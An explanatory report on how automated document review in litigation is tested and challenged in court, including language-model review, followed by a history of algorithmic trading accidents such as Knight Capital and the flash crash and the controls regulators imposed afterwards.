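Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, IBM software that could find any word or combination of words. Lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit were using it to search nearly 40,000 documents. Two of them wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned the requests into searches. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer who had made the request stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

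Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold relevant documents, and the lawyers judged the samples believing that their own searches had found them. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, averaged 20% across the 40 requests measured. The true average was probably lower, because Blair and Maron had sampled only some of the documents that the searches had not retrieved.

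The lawyers were so confident because most of what they saw was useful. On average, 79% of the documents that a search returned were relevant (a measure called precision), and nothing in those documents pointed to the relevant ones the search had missed. The lawyers searched for reports of an accident using the word "accident", but people who might have been at fault had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Another search used the phrase "trap correction", but other documents called the same thing the "wire warp", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck", which Blair and Maron discovered only after more than 40 hours of searching.

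The lawyers in Blair and Maron's test knew the case well and wanted the documents for their own defence, so they had good reason to search thoroughly. Earlier tests that favoured search software had used collections of fewer than 760 documents, where a few well-chosen words work much better. The test took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, so no law firm could repeat it for every case.

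### Untested keywords and lost privilege

Keyword search stayed routine anyway. Creative Pipe, a company facing an infringement suit in Maryland, used it to pick out privileged documents before handing over the rest. It mistakenly gave its opponent 165 documents, including several exchanges with its lawyers. In *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, Grimm (2008) ruled that the company had lost any privilege in them. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that Creative Pipe hadn't told the court which keywords it used, how it had chosen them or whether it had tested them on a sample. It also had no agreement letting it take back documents sent by mistake, although the judge had been willing to approve one. Lawyers called the ruling a cautionary tale, according to the ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Disclosure Goof Waived Attorney-Client Privilege, Judge Rules*.

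The ruling gave lawyers a strong reason to test the searches that protect their own clients' secrets, but did little to make them look harder for evidence that would help the other side. Creative Pipe's mistake came to light because its opponent had the documents. If its keywords had instead missed 165 documents that the opponent was entitled to see, probably nobody would have known, and Creative Pipe might have benefited.

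### Software that learns from lawyers

Technology-assisted review uses examples instead of guessed keywords. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which features distinguish them and ranks the rest by likely relevance. In a later version called continuous active learning, the software keeps sending reviewers the highest-ranked unread documents and learns from each decision. Reviewers usually stop when few of the new documents are relevant.

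The TREC Legal Track, a series of government-sponsored trials, let researchers compare methods on the same documents. Grossman and Cormack (2011) analysed the 2009 trial in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. Two teams using technology-assisted review did better than the official assessors could have done by reading the whole collection. This shows that such software could beat human readers, though not that every product would. CloudNine quotes a similar finding by the trials' organisers, that from 2008 to 2011 several teams achieved recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured" while people read only a fraction of the documents.

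Lawyers were slow to use the software. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote in 2011 that many seemed to be waiting for a court to approve it. He did so himself in February 2012, ruling in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), a suit by five women against an advertising company, that computer-assisted review was acceptable "in appropriate cases". Orrick's *Federal Court Approves for First Time Computer-Assisted Document Review* (2012) notes that he also described keyword search and manual review as "not very effective" in some cases. Three years later he wrote that it was "black letter law", or settled law, that courts would let a party use the software if it wanted to, as Horrigan (2016) recalls in *Judge Peck, TAR, and Cooperation in Hyles v. New York City*.

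Peck would not force anyone to use technology-assisted review, though. In *Hyles v. City of New York*, the plaintiff asked the court to require it, and the city wanted to keep using keywords. The city objected to the cost and doubted that the two sides could cooperate well enough, according to eDiscovery Law's *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016). Peck (2016) wrote that he would have liked the city to use the software and that refusing it might one day be unreasonable, but added, "We are not there yet." Law Journal Newsletters' *Gen AI and TAR* (2025) describes technology-assisted review as having become a preferred choice over the following decade.

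The better-tested software therefore spread slowly. Lawyers were cautious about it, but they went on using keyword search, a weaker and untested method, without asking permission. Keyword search was already customary, so they seldom had to defend it. A lawyer who tried the new software first risked an argument over the method and gained mainly a cheaper review, since the benefit of finding more documents went to the other side. It made sense for an individual lawyer to wait for a ruling, but in the meantime opponents went without the documents that keyword searches missed. Competition between firms seems to have done little to speed adoption.

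### How to test a search

A sample can now answer cheaply the question that took Blair and Maron six months. Suppose software picks 50,000 of 1,000,000 documents, and 40,000 of those turn out to be relevant. Precision is 80%, but the lawyers don't yet know how much the software missed. They draw a random sample of 2,000 from the 950,000 documents it left behind and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. If the sample is typical, the software missed about 9,500 relevant documents, and recall is

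40,000 / (40,000 + 9,500) = 80.8%.

Another sample might have contained 15 relevant documents or 26. The usual margin of error for a share of 1% in a sample of 2,000 is about 0.44 percentage points either way, so the software probably missed between 5,400 and 13,600 documents. That puts recall between about 75% and 88%. A sample four times as large would halve the margin of error. At a minute a document, one lawyer could read the 2,000 documents in about 33 hours.

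The 1% figure is called elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the judge explained the term and reassured lawyers who might find statistics intimidating. Elusion can mislead if a lawyer reports it alone. Suppose the software had picked 5,000 documents, of which 4,000 were relevant, and elusion among the other 995,000 was again 1%. It would have missed about 9,950 relevant documents, and recall would be 29%.

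The test also assumes that the reviewers correctly judged every document they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with 5,000,000 documents, in which testers sample each group and judge the sampled documents again.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
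| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A tester who samples only the unread documents assumes that all 250,000 documents the reviewers accepted are relevant, and estimates recall at 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%, because the reviewers rejected more relevant documents than they accepted.

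Few real reviewers are likely to be that bad, but the problem does occur in practice. Douglas Forrest's ACEDS article cites a 2024 study of 169,000 documents from an actual case. In five comparisons, sampling only the unread documents overstated recall by between 16 and 36 percentage points. In the worst, it put recall at 91% when the fuller test put it at 55%. Forrest advises plaintiffs, who usually want stricter tests of the documents they receive.

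Some judges now require the fuller test. Gilbert (2018) issued the model order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, 33 years after Blair and Maron's experiment. Maura Grossman had drafted it as the court's special master. In litigation over insulin prices, Express Scripts, which manages drug benefits, proposed excluding from the test some documents that people had already checked. In April 2025 the judge warned of "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered the company to follow the Broiler Chicken method. But she let it decide during the review when to stop, according to eDiscovery Today (2025).

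### Language models read the documents

Lawyers write down what counts as relevant, and a language model applies the description to each document without needing marked examples. *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, likens these instructions to the written guide that a law firm gives its human reviewers. Some products also explain each decision and cite the passages that support it.

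In June 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a test of Relativity's aiR, a language-model tool, on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. They compared it with 24 reviewers using Relativity's older software, which learns from the reviewers' decisions. One expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and marked 73 relevant. Cameron summarises the results in *Gen AI TAR*.

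| | Language model | Reviewers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The team with the older software had also run the usual check, which samples only the documents the software had set aside, and it gave a recall of 100%. The software had discarded almost nothing relevant, but the reviewers had rejected many relevant documents that it showed them, and the check didn't cover those. Lawyers who relied on the check would have certified a review that missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

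Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the comparison was uneven because people made the final decisions in the older process, while nobody overruled the language model. If the reviewers had decided in both, recall would have been 64% with the older software and 59.5% with the language model. If the software had decided in both, recall would have been 97.2% and 88%. The 97.2% means little, however, because the older software had passed 34,409 documents to the reviewers, about three-quarters of the collection.

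Their strongest evidence comes from a third method, which learned from a sample of 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions and did about as well as the language model. At the speed of Redgrave's reviewers, marking 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours, so a firm could have saved most of the labour without a language model. Cormack and Grossman developed this method and have a stake in it, while Keeling promoted the study on the website of Relativity, which sells both of the products it compared (Keeling, in *Results Are In*). Results from one lawsuit's documents, especially a famous lawsuit's, can't show which method is better in general.

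The expert's judgment was also uncertain. Redgrave showed him the model's reasons for marking some documents relevant when he had rejected them. He changed ten of 151 to relevant and six more to borderline, so by his later judgment he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the model had corrected him or only persuaded him, and nobody tried to persuade him to reject documents he had accepted. Reviewers normally disagree in this work. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant, so a recall of 88% means agreement with one particular lawyer.

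Lower prices will probably push lawyers towards language models whatever the tests find. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) had only 47 responses. Of the 23 respondents who priced both review by lawyers and review by language models, 18 put language-model review in a lower price band per document. Cheaper review also makes the sampling test a larger share of the bill, which gives a hurried firm more reason to cut the test.

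### Who can demand proof

In January 2026 Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* observed that no court had yet found it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents were relevant, and predicted that language models would not largely replace the usual review that year. Less than six months later, a federal court in California accepted a plan to let generative AI decide relevance in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. LinkedIn would use 25 keyword searches to narrow its files to 204,444 documents. Relativity's aiR would then decide which were relevant, and people would check samples of its decisions. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, and a colleague call this the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role.

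The plaintiffs didn't object to the model making the final decisions, but they asked the court to forbid the keyword step, to have the model read all the files of the 19 employees involved, and to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the model. Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. The files of two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, and she thought processing everything would cost too much for what it would add. She also ruled that the parties' agreed procedure required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using such software. To get test results, the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific gap in what LinkedIn had handed over.

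Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the ruling, reasoning that a language model is just another tool in a familiar process and needs no special rules. That is reasonable, but equal treatment protects the other side only if courts also demand good tests of the older software, and the judge in the insulin case demanded far more than Beeler did. Only LinkedIn has the documents needed to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs can't see the figures most likely to reveal a gap until they have already found one.

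The keyword step makes this harder. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the plaintiffs never argued that the 25 searches were deficient. They could hardly have known whether they were, since the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study misjudged searches of their own client's documents. The model also can't find documents that the keywords removed. ACEDS gives the example of keywords that find 50% of the relevant documents, followed by software that finds 70% of those. Together they find 35% of the relevant documents, even if the software passes its own test.

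Beeler's order doesn't bind other courts, and litigants can avoid the problem by agreeing on the tests in advance. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want error rates to write them into the agreed procedure before discovery begins. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes a procedure agreed in another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, that treats generative AI review as a separate category. Prosecutors have more leverage than private plaintiffs, and Holland & Knight (2026) reports that they often demand details of a company's software and AI methods, and sometimes insist that the company run generative AI before narrowing the files with keywords.

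In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted AI as an aid to human reviewers, under rigorous checks, in a December 2025 ruling in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It neither required nor banned AI review. LinkedIn's plan gave AI a larger role than the tribunal accepted.

Courts can enforce confidentiality more easily than accuracy, because proving a breach doesn't require statistics. On 2 December 2026 a Kansas judge found that a man representing himself against Airbnb had broken a court order by giving an AI agent access to the company's confidential files. According to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, the man argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge did not need to know whether the agent had read the files accurately.

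Even a litigant who loses a fight over test results has more power than most people who depend on professional work, because a litigant can ask a judge to require proof, and the opposing firm knows the judge may agree. This power matters a great deal because an opponent can look up a fabricated citation but cannot tell from the papers it receives that a document is missing. Patients generally cannot make a hospital audit its ambient scribe's notes. Clients who receive a contract or tax opinion drafted with AI generally cannot demand a test either, unless they are large enough to write one into their terms.

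## Algorithmic trading: the speed race, the accidents and the rules

Trading firms feel more pressure to keep up with rivals than law firms or hospitals do, but they also find some of their mistakes much sooner, because faulty software can lose them a large amount of money within hours. A litigant, by contrast, may never learn that a document is missing.

Algorithmic trading means letting software decide when, where and at what price to buy and sell. In its fastest form, high-frequency trading, firms make tiny profits on a very large number of trades.

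### Why a microsecond is worth money

Suppose a fund that tracks the American stock market trades in New York, while futures on the same market trade in Chicago. (A future is a contract to buy or sell later at a price fixed now.) A trading firm is offering the fund's shares at $100.00 when good news lifts the futures, so the shares are now worth $100.05. A buyer who reaches the New York exchange before the firm cancels its offer can make five cents a share. Exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first buyer can take everything on offer and leave nothing for one who arrives a microsecond (a millionth of a second) later.

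Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for the speed race, which economists call latency arbitrage. A firm can profit from news even when every firm sees it at the same moment. If six equally fast firms react, the one whose offer is now out of date cancels it in time only one time in six, because the other five are trying to buy first. It covers these losses by leaving a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which other investors pay for.

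Cramton and colleagues found that competition shortened the typical price gap between the Chicago futures and the New York fund from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same.

Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over 43 days in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races made up about 22% of trading in those shares. The most common gap between the winner and the next firm was 5 to 10 microseconds.

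The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all races together are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and their other assumptions give $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The cost to investors is about 0.005% of what they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase.

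Six firms won 82% of the races. If they also took 82% of the money, each made an average of about £8 million a year from British shares. A firm whose system fell 10 microseconds behind could immediately lose much of that income until it caught up. No one has measured so sharp a loss from falling behind in law or medicine. Even in finance, it applies only to firms that compete on speed. A pension fund that holds shares for years loses very little by being slow.

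Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Firms would have to compete on price, and being 10 microseconds faster than a rival would help only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, about one time in 10,000. Regulators had not broadly agreed on such reforms when Aquilina and colleagues wrote, and most exchanges still trade continuously.

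### Checks that slow a trader down

Before an order leaves a firm, software can check its price and size against set limits and reject it if it falls outside them. If this check takes 10 microseconds, a firm that uses it will lose many of the races it would otherwise win.

Some firms avoided the delay through what traders called naked access, in which a broker let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (2010) describes this unfiltered access as one way trading firms gained speed. Some brokers took their customers' word that they had controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, gave the example of a faulty program that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It would place $720 million of orders in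 the two minutes it might take somebody to notice.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended naked access. Brokers now had to check each order before it reached the market, block orders that looked erroneous or exceeded the firm's financial limits, and, with few exceptions, control these checks themselves. Their chief executives had to certify every year that the controls complied. The SEC wanted one standard for all brokers so that nobody could gain by choosing a market with weaker rules. It estimated average costs in the tens of thousands of dollars because it thought most brokers were already close to complying. Two critics said buying suitable systems would cost some firms more than $1 million or $2 million a year.

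The main requirements applied from July 2011, but competition for speed still affected checking. In 2012 Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges and software suppliers. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that, to save time, most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others. A few said they changed old code and began trading with it within minutes. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange interviewed, had seen at least one algorithm run out of control. One firm introduced a new bug while fixing a runaway algorithm, and that bug caused a second incident.

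This is the most direct evidence from any of the three professions that competition reduces checking, because the firms themselves gave speed as their reason. But it comes from a few dozen interviews and doesn't show whether the missing checks would have caught the errors.

The people interviewed wanted regulators to set standards and monitor whether firms met them. That makes sense in the checking game, because a firm that loses races when only it checks would not lose them for that reason if its rivals had to check too. An exchange can do much the same by running the checks itself, which delays every order equally. But exchanges compete for trading, and the researchers found that the number and speed of checks varied between exchanges.

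### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American firm, handled about a tenth of the trading volume in listed American shares. Brokers sent it small investors' orders. To win back some of this business, the New York Stock Exchange planned a Retail Liquidity Program, which would give small investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July 2012, and the exchange launched it on 1 August, 29 days later.

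According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to different markets. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had made Power Peg stop once it filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

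Engineers preparing for the new programme wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Any order that reached that server with the setting switched on would start Power Peg. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

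On 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market opening. The emails referred to SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth kept sending orders. Engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

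In about 45 minutes, Knight's software responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of its own, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight was left holding unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion and owing others worth about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

The market access rule had already applied to Knight for a year. Staff saw the unwanted shares pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Knight had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after staff left test data in a trading system, and it fixed that fault without considering whether similar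 ones existed.

Knight's owners bore most of the loss. According to Financial Advisor's *BATS Plans Retail Stock Program to Rival NYSE Initiative*, Knight gave six investors most of the company in return for $400 million. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reports that it also wrote off $143 million because the episode had weakened its brand and competitive position. Knight said in a filing quoted by Mondo Visione that the erroneous orders hadn't harmed its clients, but they did affect other traders. In 37 companies' shares, Knight made more than half of the trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost.

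### How far competition was to blame

Knight's deadline came from competition. The new programme threatened to take orders from the firm, and the consultant Henrico Dolfing (2019) writes that Knight's chief executive insisted on joining for that reason. Dolfing dates the SEC's approval a month too early, so his account needs some caution. In Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012), the finance professor James Angel says that exchanges usually test a new system on a few shares first, whereas this one started all at once.

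But Knight's rivals had the same 29 days and don't appear to have had similar problems. Knight's chief executive said the exchange was not at fault. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a post on the finance blog jrvarma.in, argues that the most serious mistakes were made long before the deadline. Knight left Power Peg on its servers in 2003 and broke it in 2005, and the post argues that not retesting it was worse than the technician's slip.

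Knight also saved little by leaving out the final check. If an unchecked installation had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $460 million loss, the average loss would be $46,000 per installation, far more than it costs to have a second technician look at eight servers. Even a firm with no rivals should have made that check. A deadline may have made the mistake more likely, but Knight had no procedure for a second check that it could have dropped in a hurry. Neglect explains the accident better than a deliberate sacrifice of safety for speed.

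The calculation is easy in hindsight. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the engineer John Allspaw warns against judging decisions by their results. He asks whether people would think Knight equally imprudent if it had lost only $1,000. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the agency's rules, so its order doesn't explain why the engineers' choices seemed sensible to them at the time. Share trading has no equivalent of the independent American board that investigates plane crashes.

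Allspaw is right that we can't tell from the SEC's order how unusual Knight was. Some of the firms in the Chicago Fed interviews also lacked strict procedures for installing code, and they may have been luckier. His objection applies less to Knight's lack of a limit on its total exposure. Before the accident, the SEC had told every broker to have one, so we don't need hindsight to notice that it was missing.

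### Programs that worked as designed

The herding that regulators fear among AI traders has already happened with much simpler programs. In the 1980s, American pension funds used portfolio insurance to limit their losses. They used computer models to decide how many futures to sell, and sold more the further share prices fell. This could protect a single fund, but by October 1987 funds worth an estimated $60 billion to $90 billion were using it. If $80 billion of funds sell 2% of their holdings for every 1% fall in the market, a 5% fall triggers $8 billion of sales, which push prices down further.

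On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6% in a day. The Brady Commission, which President Reagan set up to investigate, found that portfolio insurers had sold futures worth about $4 billion, more than 40% of that day's volume excluding floor traders. Their selling can't be the whole explanation, since share prices also collapsed in countries where hardly anybody used portfolio insurance.

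In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to an already nervous market and one very large sale. A fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading stopped the fall.

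Later research largely supports this account of the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun analysed trading records in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and concluded that these traders hadn't started the fall but had made it worse. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

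Budish, Cramton and Shim told the futures regulator that matching orders in batches would also make small flash crashes less likely. They reasoned partly that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

### The rules that followed

| What went wrong | Control that followed |
|---|---|
| The crash of October 1987 | Halts to the whole American share market after a large fall, from 1988 |
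| Naked access | The market access rule, which the SEC proposed in January 2010 and mostly applied from July 2011 |
| The flash crash of May 2010 | Pauses in single shares from June 2010, and limits on how far a share price can move from 2013 |
| Failures at exchanges, including several in 2012 | Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014 |

A regulator can act before a disaster, as the SEC did when it proposed the market access rule more than three months before the flash crash. The rule didn't prevent Knight's accident, but it let the SEC punish the firm for lacking controls and not just for the accident.

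Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms to test their systems and report failures. In May 2012 a fault at the Nasdaq exchange disrupted the first day of trading in Facebook's shares. According to the Chicago Fed, the Swiss bank UBS reportedly lost more than $350 million as a result, and Knight, whose own accident came less than three months later, lost $35.4 million. Regulation SCI does not cover brokers such as Knight, so they still depend on the market access rule.

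European Union rules went further in January 2018, requiring firms that use trading algorithms to test them before launch, assess their controls every year, and have a kill switch that can cancel all their orders at once. Britain kept these requirements after it left the EU. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American exchanges halted the whole share market four times, and it reopened each time.

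### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for dollars, creating an order worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, a data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of a unit. The figure that the trader checked therefore showed 58 million, as expected.

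A window then appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. Automatic blocks stopped more than half of the order, and other controls suspended much of what remained. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and several European share indices briefly fell.

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. A monitoring employee, covering for an absent team, didn't pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another monitoring team didn't email colleagues until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

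Citigroup's New York desk had blocked orders of excessive total value for about nine years, but its London desk had no such block. The desks did the same kind of business for the same bank, so competition is a poor explanation for the difference. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It fined Citigroup £33.9 million, in what the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) calls the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup another £27.8 million.

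### How far checking has caught up

The British regulator's latest review, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), is more encouraging. It examined ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. The firms introduced algorithms slowly, and some started with small trades that staff watched closely. Firms' annual assessments of their own controls had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018.

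The weaknesses were mostly in the less visible parts of checking. Some firms had outdated policies or tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. Some firms' compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's testing, as many financial firms now do with AI. The FCA required two firms to give formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

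Ten British firms in 2025 aren't directly comparable with the mostly American firms the Chicago Fed interviewed in 2012. But speed still matters to such firms, and it no longer seems to keep them from making basic checks. The improvement took about 13 years, or nearly 40 counting from the 1987 crash. Meanwhile, Knight's shareholders lost most of their company, and other investors lost money in crashes they had done nothing to cause.

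Trading firms had two advantages over law firms and hospitals. Their worst errors lost them money within minutes, so it was clear that a check had failed and who had to pay. One regulator could also impose the same check on every competitor in a market, so a firm didn't lose business by adopting it. The second advantage is limited when trouble spreads between markets. The flash crash, for example, began in futures and spread to shares, which a different American regulator oversees.

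Exchanges and regulators have done less about harm that builds up slowly. One exchange told the Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that gradually accumulated shares. The cost of the speed race also builds up gradually, through charges that investors never see, such as an extra 50p on a £10,000 trade. Regulators have been able to change how exchanges match orders for as long as they have been able to require kill switches, but most exchanges still reward the fastest firm.
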